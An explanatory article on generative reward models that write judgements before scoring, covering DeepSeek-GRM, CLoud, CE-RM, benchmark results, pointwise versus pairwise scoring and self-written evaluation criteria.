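# Generative reward models that write a judgement of each response

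## What a reward model is and why some write out a judgement

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers use the scores to train the language model to produce responses that score well, or to choose the highest-scoring of several sampled responses. Most reward models take a query and a response and output a single number without an explanation. A generative reward model writes an assessment of the response in ordinary language that includes the score, and a few lines of code then extract it.

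A lot of training needs no reward model. A program can compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run tests on code the model writes. But nobody can write a program to check most of what people ask for, such as a condolence letter or a plain-English summary of a lease. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, which introduced the DeepSeek-GRM models, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that outside the checkable domains the criteria are more varied and complex, and there is often no reference answer.

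People can still tell which of two condolence letters is better. They just can't read every letter that a language model writes during training. So developers collect a limited number of human preferences, train a reward model to predict them, and let the reward model do the scoring from then on. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, set out its three stages:

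1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example prompts and responses.
2. They sample pairs of responses from that model, human annotators mark the better one in each pair, and the developers train a reward model on the results.
3. The language model, now called the policy, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

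The third stage usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first. The reward model only approximates the annotators' judgements, and it learned from responses that resembled that earlier model's, so its scores may mean very little for responses that are very different.

Choosing among finished answers is simpler. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to the same query, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The language model's weights don't change.

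### From comparisons to scores, and from scores to training

Annotators compare responses, but training needs a number for each. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. It treats every response as having a hidden score r, and it makes the probability of one response beating another depend only on the gap between their scores:

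P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. "Chosen" and "rejected" are the standard labels for the better and worse response in a preference pair. If a reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model assigns an 82% probability to the annotator's choice. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. This loss is about 0.20 here. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would change the model's weights much more. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss.

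Reinforcement learning then has to decide whether a score is good for the query at hand, since some queries are harder than others. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard algorithm, typically trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, does without one. For each query it samples a group of outputs, called rollouts, and scores them all. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

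advantage of output i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four outputs receive rewards of 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first output more likely and the last one less likely, and the middle two have almost no effect. GRPO can train any model that produces text, including a reward model that writes judgements, and DeepSeek-GRM's training uses it.

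### A number, a text with a number attached, or text alone

Liu and colleagues sort reward models by what comes out of them: scalar, semi-scalar or generative.

A scalar reward model outputs a number directly. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench* that developers often build one by taking a language model and replacing the final layers, which produce the next word, with a linear layer that produces a single value. The resulting model takes little compute to run, but it has to make its entire assessment in one pass through the network, without writing out any reasoning.

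*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this goes wrong. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters scored three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is false, but it got 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence, padded with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, got 4.66, so best-of-3 sampling would have given the user the padded wrong answer. One hand-picked example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a developer can't tell from the score alone whether the model missed the error or detected it but gave more weight to length.

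A semi-scalar reward model first writes a judgement, then produces a score from a separate output layer. The standard example is CLoud, which Ankner, Paul and colleagues built on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, 2024). CLoud keeps the layer that produces words and adds a second one, the reward head, that produces a number. Given a query and a response, the model writes a judgement, which this paper and many others call a "critique". The reward head then takes the query, response and critique together and outputs a score. In the paper's illustration, a response receives a reward of 0.379 after the critique faults it for leaving something out.

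Ankner and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on critiques by a much larger one, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They then replaced those critiques in the dataset with ones the fine-tuned model wrote, and trained the reward head on these with the Bradley–Terry loss, along with a language-modelling loss to keep the model's writing from getting worse. In use, the reward head only gets the model's own critiques, and a head trained on the larger model's critiques did clearly worse.

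CLoud scored higher on the RewardBench test than scalar models built on the same base models, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. With best-of-16 sampling on 500 open-ended prompts, the gains in win rate were smaller, at 1.84 and 0.89 points. The scalar models were trained on the same kind of preference labels but not on the 405B model's critiques, so some of the improvement may come from the 405B model's knowledge rather than from writing critiques.

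A generative reward model has no reward head. All it produces is text, and the score is part of the text. In DeepSeek-GRM the scores are by default whole numbers from 1 to 10. An invented example shows what such a judgement looks like. Suppose the query is how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the response is that it keeps for two weeks and is safe as long as it smells fine. The model might write:

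> The user needs to know when the rice stops being safe, so accuracy matters most here, and clarity second. Two weeks is far too long. The usual advice is to eat refrigerated rice within a few days. The smell test makes the answer worse, because rice can contain bacterial toxins that have no odour. The response is short and easy to follow, but a person who followed it could fall ill. Score: 2

A program finds the "2" after "Score:" and passes it on as the reward. Most training makes no further use of the rest of the text, though a developer can read it to see what faults it describes. Because the model samples its text word by word, a second run on the same response may produce a different judgement and score, whereas a scalar model normally returns the same number every time. The same kind of generative model can also grade a single response or compare two.

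### From prompted judges to trained ones

The idea started in 2023, when the researchers who built MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, prompted a strong general-purpose model to judge responses. This practice is now known as LLM-as-a-judge, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats "generative reward modeling" as another name for it. The textbook reprints the 2023 prompt, which instructs the model to compare two responses, give a short explanation, ignore the order and length of the responses, and end with a verdict in a fixed format. According to Mahan and colleagues, the 2023 work found that such judges could agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agree with each other.

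Mahan and colleagues found that prompting a smaller model to judge responses was less accurate than training a reward model. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. It picked the better response 52.25% of the time when it had to answer immediately, barely above chance, and 67.75% of the time when it reasoned in writing first. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same dataset reached roughly 73 to 74%.

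To improve the judge, the researchers sampled written comparisons from the model and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the human label. They then trained the model to favour the reasoning that had led to correct verdicts over the reasoning that had led to wrong ones. This raised its accuracy from 67.4% to 73.9%, level with the scalar model. Training on only the correct examples left it at 67.4%. On familiar data, writing out a judgement was therefore no more accurate than using a scalar model. But the paper reports that its trained generative models beat Bradley–Terry models by 10 to 45% on data unlike the training set. Its figures for generative models come from a majority vote over 32 samples, so a single written judgement would presumably do worse.

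Theirs was among the first trained generative reward models, though not the first. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, lists Auto-J, a 2023 model that could already write judgements of single responses as well as of pairs. DeepSeek-GRM followed in April 2025. Its main version has 27 billion parameters and is built on Google's Gemma 2. It writes its own criteria for each query, then its judgement, and gives each response an individual score. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 and the models they used are now dated, but the design is still in use. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) traces the same development up to this year's work on supervising the written reasons as well as the verdict.

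### How researchers test reward models

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best test of a reward model is whether training on its scores produces a good language model, but that each such test requires a full training run. Most researchers use a substitute that takes less compute: they take queries with responses of known ranking, have the reward model score each response, and count how often the better response gets the higher score. Random scoring gets 50% with two responses per query, and 25% with one good response among four.

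RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues, March 2024) made this format standard. It has 2,985 queries on chat, trickier chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, June 2025), has 1,865 harder queries, most of them real user questions that had not appeared in earlier tests. The model usually has to find one right response among four, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, staying on topic, and "ties". Ties questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers, so they have their own scoring rule. A good reward model should place all the right answers above all the wrong ones without strongly favouring any one right answer.

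RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect errors in responses with an attractive style. For most of its queries, Liu, Yao and colleagues took both the right and the wrong response from GPT-4o and produced each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This gives nine pairings of a right and a wrong response per query. When the wrong response had the more attractive style, one of the best scalar models of the time scored 46.6%, below chance.

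JudgeBench also tests correctness rather than taste. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it as having 350 pairs of responses written by GPT-4o and 270 pairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one response in each pair objectively more correct.

PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, tests human preference and correctness separately. One part has 16,038 pairs of responses that visitors to the website Chatbot Arena voted on. The other has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 sampled responses that a program can mark right or wrong.

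*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 kinds of request, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. It tests reward models on pairs of responses and on longer lists, where a model passes only if it ranks the winner above every loser. Each list has at least two losers, so random scores would pass at most a third of the time. GPT-4 provided the labels, which matched human annotators' labels on a sample of 200 pairs 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness, so a reward model that agreed perfectly with those annotators would still lose about a quarter of the points.

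## Scoring one response alone or several side by side

A reward model can read the responses to a query one at a time or all together, and it can score each one or only name the best. Papers describe these choices as pointwise, pairwise or listwise, but not all papers define the terms the same way.

Suppose a query has three answers, A, B and C.

- Pointwise scoring gives each response its own number, such as 7 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C.
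- Pairwise scoring picks the better of two responses. A pairwise judge that gets A and B might pick A, and a developer who also wants to place C has to run it again.
- Listwise scoring puts the whole set in order, here C, A, B. In the taxonomy of *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on reward systems for open-ended tasks, a listwise judge may also return only the top few.

A ranking carries less information than a set of scores. Scores of 7, 4 and 8 produce the same ranking as scores of 3, 1 and 4, but in the second case all three responses are poor. Pointwise scoring also works when there is only one response, while the other two methods need at least one more for comparison.

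### Two things called pointwise

Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek-GRM pointwise because every response gets its own score. Leaving out the criteria, which the model writes first, their formula is:

C ~ r_θ(x, y_1, …, y_n)

(S_1, …, S_n) = extract(C), where each S_i is a whole number from 1 to 10

Here x is the query, y_1 to y_n are the responses, and r_θ is the reward model with weights θ. The sign ~ means the model samples the judgement C. The default prompt contains all n responses and an instruction to compare them. The judgement ends with a list of scores in the same order as the responses, such as "7, 4, 8", which a program splits into separate scores.

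Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, use the same word for a model that gets one response at a time:

p_θ(c, s | x, y) = p_θ(c | x, y) · p_θ(s | x, y, c)

The left side is the probability that the model writes judgement c and score s, given query x and response y. The right side splits this into the probability of the judgement and the probability of the score given that judgement. No other response appears in the formula, so to score three answers, a developer runs the model three times, with only one answer in each run. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) also scores responses this way.

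A generative reward model can score several responses side by side (joint scoring) or one response alone (isolated scoring). DeepSeek-GRM can do both, since the number of responses in its formula, n, can be 1, but most of its published tests use an n of at least 2.

This has led to a disagreement over where DeepSeek-GRM belongs. Hu and colleagues list it as pointwise in their results table and Song and colleagues list it as pairwise, though both report the same scores, 86.0 on RewardBench and 59.8 on the correctness part of PPE. "Pointwise" fits the model's output, which is one score per response, while "pairwise" fits the test setup, in which the prompt held two responses and the higher score decided the winner. Song and colleagues define listwise models as those that evaluate a whole candidate set and output a ranking or scores, so "listwise" would fit their own definitions better than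 "pairwise". *J1* (2025), which trains several types of judge, also uses "pairwise" for joint scoring with n = 2, in a variant that scores both responses in a pair.

Asking whether adding another candidate to the prompt could change a response's score is more useful than going by the method's label. In isolated scoring it can't, because the prompt has room for only one response. The score may still vary from run to run, but the other responses don't affect the chance of getting, say, a 7. In joint scoring, an answer that says cooked rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge might get a 2 by itself but a 4 beside an answer that says two months, because it looks more cautious by comparison.

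When a developer turns a pairwise judge's results into scores, each response's score also depends on which other responses it was compared with. A response that wins five of its seven comparisons has a win rate of 71%, and losing to an eighth, stronger opponent would lower it to 63%.

### When the other candidates should matter

For some queries, a response can't be judged without seeing the others. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) uses the task of picking the median of three numbers. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but the median of 2, 5 and 1 is 2. If scores don't vary between runs and ties always break the same way, a model that scores each number separately gives 2 and 5 the same scores in both sets. It therefore ranks them in the same order and gets at least one set wrong. Choosing the most distinctive of eight slogans would be a more everyday case. Scoring the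 candidates together makes the right answer possible, though the model still has to learn to use the comparison.

For most queries, the quality of an answer doesn't depend on what else was submitted. Advice about rice, for example, is no safer because another answer gave worse advice. Seeing the other answers may still help a judge notice differences, such as a step that one includes and another leaves out. According to *EvoRS*, both pairwise and listwise judging help distinguish responses to the same query that differ only subtly. But the other answers can also change the score for reasons unrelated to quality.

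Guerra, Qu and Hu measured such a pull in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026). They had a language model answer a question, showed it statements from six named people, and had it answer again. The six might all support the correct answer, all support the same wrong one, or split evenly. Six judge models then rated the final answer from 1 to 5, once with only the question and answer in the prompt and once with the six statements added. The answer was identical both times, so any systematic change in the rating came from the judge. The ratings did change, in opposite directions for different judges, so a developer couldn't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

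This experiment is close to a test of adding a candidate, but the statements were short opinions given in the prompt as background, and the judges didn't have to score them. It also used prompted judges, and reward models trained for joint scoring may be steadier.

*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) studies language models that score search results, often 20 at a time. It defines the "width effect" as the difference between a candidate's score in such a group and its score alone. It distinguishes this from the effects of changing the candidates' order and of swapping one candidate for another. Adding a response to a joint prompt can cause all three effects at once.

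Order is the easiest of these to deal with. Liu and colleagues shuffle the responses before each sampled judgement, so no response benefits from always coming first when they add up the judgements. Isolated scoring doesn't have this problem, as *J1* notes of its own pointwise variant.

### What DeepSeek's pair and list test measured

Liu and colleagues checked whether the number of responses in the prompt affects DeepSeek-GRM by running RMB's lists of responses in two ways. With pair input, the model got the winner and one loser at a time, and it passed only if the winner scored higher in every pair. With list input, it got all the responses at once, and it passed if the winner had the highest score.

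| RMB lists | Pair input | List input |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 62.1% | 62.3% |
| Harmlessness | 57.5% | 57.0% |

The differences are half a point or less, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the model's performance is not sensitive to the type of input. That is a fair conclusion if the goal is to pick the best response, but the results don't show that the scores stay the same. For example, a model judging responses in pairs might give the winner 8 both times and the two losers 6 and 5, then give the three responses 6, 4 and 3 when it judges them together. It picks the winner both ways, but every score has dropped by two points. Similar pass rates also don't mean that the model passed on the same queries, since gains on some could cancel losses on others.

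Both inputs also contain at least two responses, so the test doesn't measure how accuracy would change if DeepSeek-GRM scored each response by itself. A developer would have to run the same lists with one response per prompt to measure that. To check whether the scores are stable, they would have to record one response's score as the rest of the list changed.

How much a shift in scores matters depends on how the scores are used. If all the rollouts for a query are in one prompt and the comparison raises every score by the same amount, GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group's mean. It doesn't remove a shift that affects only some of the responses. If a developer instead keeps every response that scores 8 or more across many prompts, no mean is subtracted, so even a uniform shift can change which responses are kept.

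### Scoring a single response

Scoring responses in isolation has to be tested on data with one response per query. Liu and colleagues used ReaLMistake, which Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. It contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three kinds of task: writing a maths word problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against supplied evidence, and answering factual questions, some of which rest on a false premise. Fourteen expert annotators spent 90 hours marking whether each response contained an error. They found errors in about 62% of GPT-4's responses and about 80% of Llama 2's.

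A reward model that scores responses from 1 to 10 doesn't directly classify them as correct or faulty, and any cutoff between the two would be arbitrary. Evaluations usually avoid choosing a cutoff by using ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. If two correct responses score 8 and 6 and two faulty ones score 6 and 3, the correct response scores higher in three of the four possible pairings and ties in the other, which gives 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. Random scores would give 50%. The two responses in a pairing usually answer different queries, so a model can't do well just by correctly ranking answers to the same query.

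| Model | ROC-AUC on ReaLMistake |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B-it, prompted | 65.8% |
| Scalar reward model on Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one judgement | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version), prompted | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, voting@8 | 74.4% |

Gemma-2-27B-it is Google's instruction-tuned version of the model that DeepSeek started from, so the 6.4-point gap between it and DeepSeek-GRM roughly measures what reward training added. A smaller, 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM scored 3.0 points higher than the corresponding chat model (64.9% against 61.9%). DeepSeek-GRM's 2.9-point lead over the scalar model is less certain. A standard approximation puts the sampling error at about 1.7 points for a score near 72% on 900 responses, so that lead is suggestive at best, and the 0.1-point gap between GPT-4o and voting@8 is too small to indicate a difference.

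Voting@8, which adds up the scores from eight judgements of the same response, gained 2.2 points here. Kamoi and colleagues had found that majority voting did not help prompted models detect errors on this benchmark. The difference may arise because a majority vote returns only "error" or "no error", whereas the sum of eight scores ranges from 8 to 80 and can separate responses that would tie on a single score.

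So DeepSeek-GRM can score a response on its own, but the evidence covers only a narrow kind of quality. Kamoi and colleagues chose tasks whose errors are objective and left out ones like summarisation, where annotators can't reliably agree on what counts as a mistake. DeepSeek's single-response training examples were even narrower, because they came only from questions with a checkable answer, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Neither those examples nor the test covers scoring something like a condolence letter on its own, the kind of writing a developer would most want a reward model for.

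### How many judgements eight responses need

GRPO needs a reward for every response in a group, and groups of eight are common. Scoring each response alone takes eight judgements, while comparing every pair takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28. Many pairwise judges favour a response because of its position in the pair, so a careful developer runs each pair in both orders, which makes 56. The number of comparisons grows quadratically with the size of the group, which Hu and colleagues give as one reason why pairwise models are hard to use in reinforcement learning.

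| Scheme | Judgements for n responses | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Isolated scoring | n | 8 | 32 |
| Knockout tournament | n − 1 | 7 | 31 |
| One reference response | n − 1 | 7 | 31 |
| Four random opponents each | 4n | 32 | 128 |
| All pairs, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 496 |
| All pairs, both orders | n(n − 1) | 56 | 992 |

The table is only a rough guide to compute because judgements vary in length. Each pairwise judgement requires reading two responses, so 28 of them require 56 readings, compared with eight for isolated scoring. Joint scoring needs only one judgement, but the prompt must include all eight responses and the judgement must discuss them all. A bad joint judgement can also distort every score in the group, while a bad isolated judgement affects only one.

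The knockout tournament comes from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced RRM, a pairwise model that reasons at length before choosing a winner. RRM takes exactly two responses, to leave room for the reasoning, and doesn't allow ties. In a tournament, responses are paired at random and the winners advance. Each match eliminates one response, so choosing among eight takes seven matches. (Song and colleagues put the number of comparisons at roughly n log n, which is too high.) On maths problems with eight candidate answers, the tournament's pick was correct 88.2% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter RRM. Using ratings from a round robin, in which each response is compared with all the others, gave 88.5%. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 90.0% and 90.3%. For best-of-N sampling, the tournament therefore loses very little accuracy while using a quarter of the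 comparisons. But it mainly identifies a winner, and gives much less information about how the other seven compare.

*Writing-Zero* (2025), which trains models for creative writing, reduces the number of comparisons by picking one response at random from the group as a reference and having the judge compare each of the others with it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) says this keeps the better signal of pairwise judging while the number of comparisons grows only linearly with the size of the group. Song and colleagues object that nobody has quantified what the shortcut loses. Some loss seems hard to avoid if the judge returns only a winner. When the reference happens to be the best of eight responses, for example, the other seven all lose to it, and the comparisons don't show how those seven rank against each other.

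*Reward Reasoning Model* used neither shortcut in its reinforcement learning experiment. It compared each of the eight responses with four others chosen at random, then used the Elo formula from chess to turn the wins and losses into ratings. Song and colleagues count 4 × 8 = 32 comparisons per query, against eight evaluations for their isolated scorer, and say that isolated scoring cuts the reward model's computation to 25%. The count is right, but comparing every pair once would take only 28 comparisons. The random scheme can exceed that because the same pair can be drawn twice, once for each response. If the draws are independent, about 23 of the 28 pairs occur on average, and about nine of those occur twice. So part of the saving comes from an inefficient way of choosing opponents. Isolated scoring would need 29% as many judgements as comparing every pair once, and one more judgement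 than a one-reference scheme.

The number of judgements is therefore a good reason to avoid comparing every pair, but not to avoid pairwise judging in general. Accuracy, ties and measured training time also matter when choosing between pairwise judging and scoring each response alone.

### Verifiers and process reward models

People sometimes confuse these reward models with verifiers that check whether an answer to a query matches a reference solution. A language model can do this checking and write out its reasons, so the output may look the same, but the task is much easier. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM reference answers on the correctness part of PPE, its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions within that benchmark, it rose from 55.6% to 99.8%. Guerra and colleagues found a similar gap when judges rated responses one at a time.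 Their judges gave a 4 or 5 to answers known to be correct 73.3% of the time without the benchmark's answer and 97.5% of the time with it. A judge's high score when it has the solution therefore doesn't show how well it would do on queries that have none.

A process reward model scores each step of a response, so a ten-step solution to a maths problem gets ten scores. Training can then reward the good steps and penalise the one where the reasoning went wrong. The models covered here are outcome reward models, which give the whole response one score, even when the written judgement identifies a faulty step. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-GRM could also score individual steps, and cite its results on RewardBench's reasoning questions, most of which come from a dataset built for process reward models. But RewardBench uses whole solutions, and a model can prefer the correct one without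 being able to find the faulty step in the other.

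## Criteria written for each query

A reward model that scores responses to many kinds of queries needs a way to apply different standards to different queries. For example, a proof has to be valid but doesn't have to be interesting, and a poem doesn't have to be true. An answer about which cleaning products remove limescale should warn against mixing some of them, even if the user didn't ask.

A generative reward model can judge responses against a written list of criteria, whereas a scalar reward model has to encode its criteria in its weights. People can write one list to use for all queries, or the model can write a new list for each query.

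### One list for everything

The practice of giving a model written standards goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. People write a set of principles, and a model uses them to give the feedback that human annotators would otherwise give. Liu and colleagues object that such lists are static, limited in scope and possibly biased, and they wanted a model that could write its own principles.

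IRPM still uses the same six criteria for every query, which are listed in its prompt: instruction following, relevance, factual accuracy, completeness, clarity and safety. The prompt then describes five score bands. A response that scores 8 to 10 is nearly flawless on all six criteria, while one that scores 4 to 6 is partly helpful but has significant flaws. Harmful content puts a response in the lowest band, 0 to 1, whatever its other merits.

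The prompt doesn't explain how to weigh the other five dimensions against each other, so the model has to infer that factual accuracy matters much more in a summary of a lease than in a poem about a dragon. Even with a fixed list, then, the model can judge different queries by different standards, but it may never state them.

### A new list for each query

DeepSeek-GRM writes its criteria first and its judgement second:

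p_1, …, p_m ~ p_θ(x, y_1, …, y_n)

C ~ r_θ(x, y_1, …, y_n, p_1, …, p_m)

Here p_1 to p_m are the criteria, and x, y and C are again the query, the responses and the judgement. The functions p_θ and r_θ are the same model, with weights θ. The model reads the query and all the responses, writes the criteria, and then writes the judgement.

Liu and colleagues published the model's output for two very different queries. One user wanted a review for a behavioural neuroscience exam, with explanations that used analogies or metaphors. The other wanted a JavaScript function that lists the terms of a number sequence.

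| Neuroscience review | JavaScript function |
|---|---|
| Depth of analogies and metaphors (30%) | Correctness of the calculation (40%) |
| Coverage of the core information (30%) | Code structure and readability (30%) |
| Clarity and organisation (20%) | Handling of edge cases (20%) |
| Engagement and appeal (20%) | Efficiency (10%) |

DeepSeek-GRM scored two neuroscience answers that both covered the material. It gave 9 to the one with more creative analogies and 8 to the other, and this ranking matched the benchmark's label. A scalar model with the same base model ranked them in the opposite order.

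For the second query, one function was correct and the other had an extra term in its formula. DeepSeek-GRM judged the pair three times. The first time, it wrote a different list of criteria from the one in the table, wrongly found a mistake in both functions, and gave each an 8. In the other two runs, it used the list in the table and gave the correct function 9 and 10 and the faulty one 5 and 7.

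The percentage weights are less precise than they look. In two of the three runs, the model wrote its weighted criteria and then scored the functions under four other headings: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. It didn't calculate the final score from the weights. The weights can still affect the result, and Liu and colleagues blame badly chosen ones for some of the model's errors.

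### How much self-written criteria help

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues checked whether criteria improve a judge. They had GPT-4o write criteria and score the responses four times for each query, and kept the criteria that had led to the correct verdict. They then tested GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B-it with no criteria, with criteria each model wrote itself, and with the filtered criteria. The tests were Chat Hard, which is RewardBench's set of 456 trickier chat queries, and the part of PPE based on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check.

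| Judge and criteria | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, self-written | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it, none | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it, self-written | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it, filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Writing its own criteria did not improve GPT-4o's score. Using the filtered criteria added 1.7 points on Chat Hard, or about eight queries. Gemma gained more, with 4.9 points from its own criteria and another 4.0 from the filtered ones. But GPT-4o wrote the filtered criteria, so Gemma's second gain may come partly from using a stronger model's criteria. Testing Gemma with GPT-4o's unfiltered criteria would have separated this effect from that of filtering.

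The bigger problem is that the filter used the correct answers. A developer can't filter this way on new queries, because the better response isn't known in advance. The filter may also have leaked the answer into the criteria. GPT-4o had read both responses when it wrote the criteria, so if the better response happened to be shorter, a list that stressed brevity was more likely to pass the filter. The experiment shows that a judge's accuracy depends on its criteria, but it probably overstates how much a judge could gain from criteria produced without the answer.

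DeepSeek then trained the model to write criteria that lead to correct verdicts. The trained DeepSeek-GRM-27B averaged 69.9% over four benchmarks, while a version that wrote no criteria averaged 67.5%. Without criteria, scores dropped by 4.0 points on RewardBench and by 1.6 to 1.9 points on the others. This is better evidence because the model had no access to the correct answers during the test. However, the version without criteria also wrote less before scoring, so some of the difference might come from the extra text rather than the criteria.

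DeepSeek-GRM's criteria also worked for another judge. With them, GPT-4o scored 58.3% on IFEval and 78.1% on Chat Hard, where it had scored slightly lower, 77.8%, with its own filtered criteria. Giving DeepSeek-GRM those filtered criteria lowered its Chat Hard score from 78.3% to 77.0%. A 27-billion-parameter model had therefore learned to write criteria at least as useful as GPT-4o's filtered ones. But DeepSeek-GRM, too, reads the responses before it writes its criteria, so the criteria may hint at which response it prefers. GPT-4o may have followed those hints, and its Chat Hard score was almost the same as DeepSeek-GRM's own.

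### One list for all the responses to a query

Criteria that depend on the response cause another problem when the model scores each response alone. Suppose the model scores two condolence letters. For a short, warm letter, it writes criteria that give the most weight to warmth and brevity. For a long letter that offers help with the funeral, it gives the most weight to practical support and thoroughness. Each letter meets its own criteria well and gets an 8, but the two scores measure different things.

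Hu and colleagues make this objection in their paper on CE-RM, and list DeepSeek-GRM among the models that use evaluation criteria. The objection applies to DeepSeek-GRM when it scores one response at a time, or when a developer splits a large group of responses over several prompts, but not when it scores all the responses jointly in one prompt, since one list of criteria then covers them all.

Their remedy is to have the model write the criteria from the query alone and use the same list for every response. They compared three ways of prompting Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, to score responses in isolation:

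- Direct: e_i ~ r_θ(x, y_i)
- Explicit criteria: c_i, e_i ~ r_θ(x, y_i)
- Unified criteria: c ~ r_θ(x), then e_i ~ r_θ(x, y_i, c)

Here e_i is the evaluation of response y_i, including its score, and c stands for the criteria. The c has a subscript for explicit criteria, because each response gets its own list, but not for unified criteria.

| Benchmark | Responses per query | Direct | Explicit criteria | Unified criteria |
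|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Unified criteria beat explicit ones by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points on the three benchmarks. Hu and colleagues conclude that a shared list becomes more useful as the number of responses grows. That makes sense, but three benchmarks are weak evidence for a trend, and they also differ in difficulty and content. Some of the gain may come from other differences between the prompts. Only the prompt for unified criteria asked for a minimal list with no overlaps and the most important items first, and only that prompt let the model consider points outside the list.

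The researchers then trained a small model, CE-RM-4B, to work this way. They measured how much its scores varied between runs, averaged over the same three benchmarks. In one test, the model wrote a single list of criteria and used it to judge the response four times. In the other, it wrote a new list before each of the four judgements.

| Model | Variance, same list | Variance, new lists | Accuracy |
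|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.621 | 1.423 | 72.8% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 0.482 | 0.893 | 76.5% |
| CE-RM-4B, with lists by the fine-tuned model | 0.227 | 0.515 | 80.0% |
| CE-RM-4B | 0.181 | 0.441 | 81.1% |

Training reduced both kinds of variance by about 70%. All four models wrote their lists of criteria from the query alone, so unifying the criteria can't have caused the reduction.

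The gap between the two variance columns is a better argument for sharing one list across responses. Before training, writing a new list each time more than doubled the variance, to 1.423, a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Subtracting the variance for a single list, which comes from the judging itself, leaves about 0.80, so the choice of list accounted for roughly 56% of the total. After training, it accounted for 59%. A developer who lets the model write a new list for every response adds this noise to every comparison between responses.

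The third row combines the fully trained judge with criteria lists from the earlier, fine-tuned model. This combination is 80.0% accurate, compared with 76.5% for the fine-tuned model and 81.1% for the full CE-RM. So about three-quarters of the gain from the last stage of training came from better judging, and the rest from better criteria. Hu and colleagues also report that a policy trained on CE-RM's scores did better than one trained on scores from a version without unified criteria.

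### What a list misses when it ignores the response

A list written from the query alone can't anticipate every fault. If a user asks for a bread recipe and one response adds that sourdough cures diabetes, that claim is a serious fault, but no sensible list for a bread recipe would cover medical advice. CE-RM's prompt therefore lets the model add an item called "Other Point(s)", under which it can reward or penalise anything outside the list. This brings back a little of the inconsistency that the shared list removed. Hu and colleagues don't report how often the model uses the option or whether it makes the scores more accurate.

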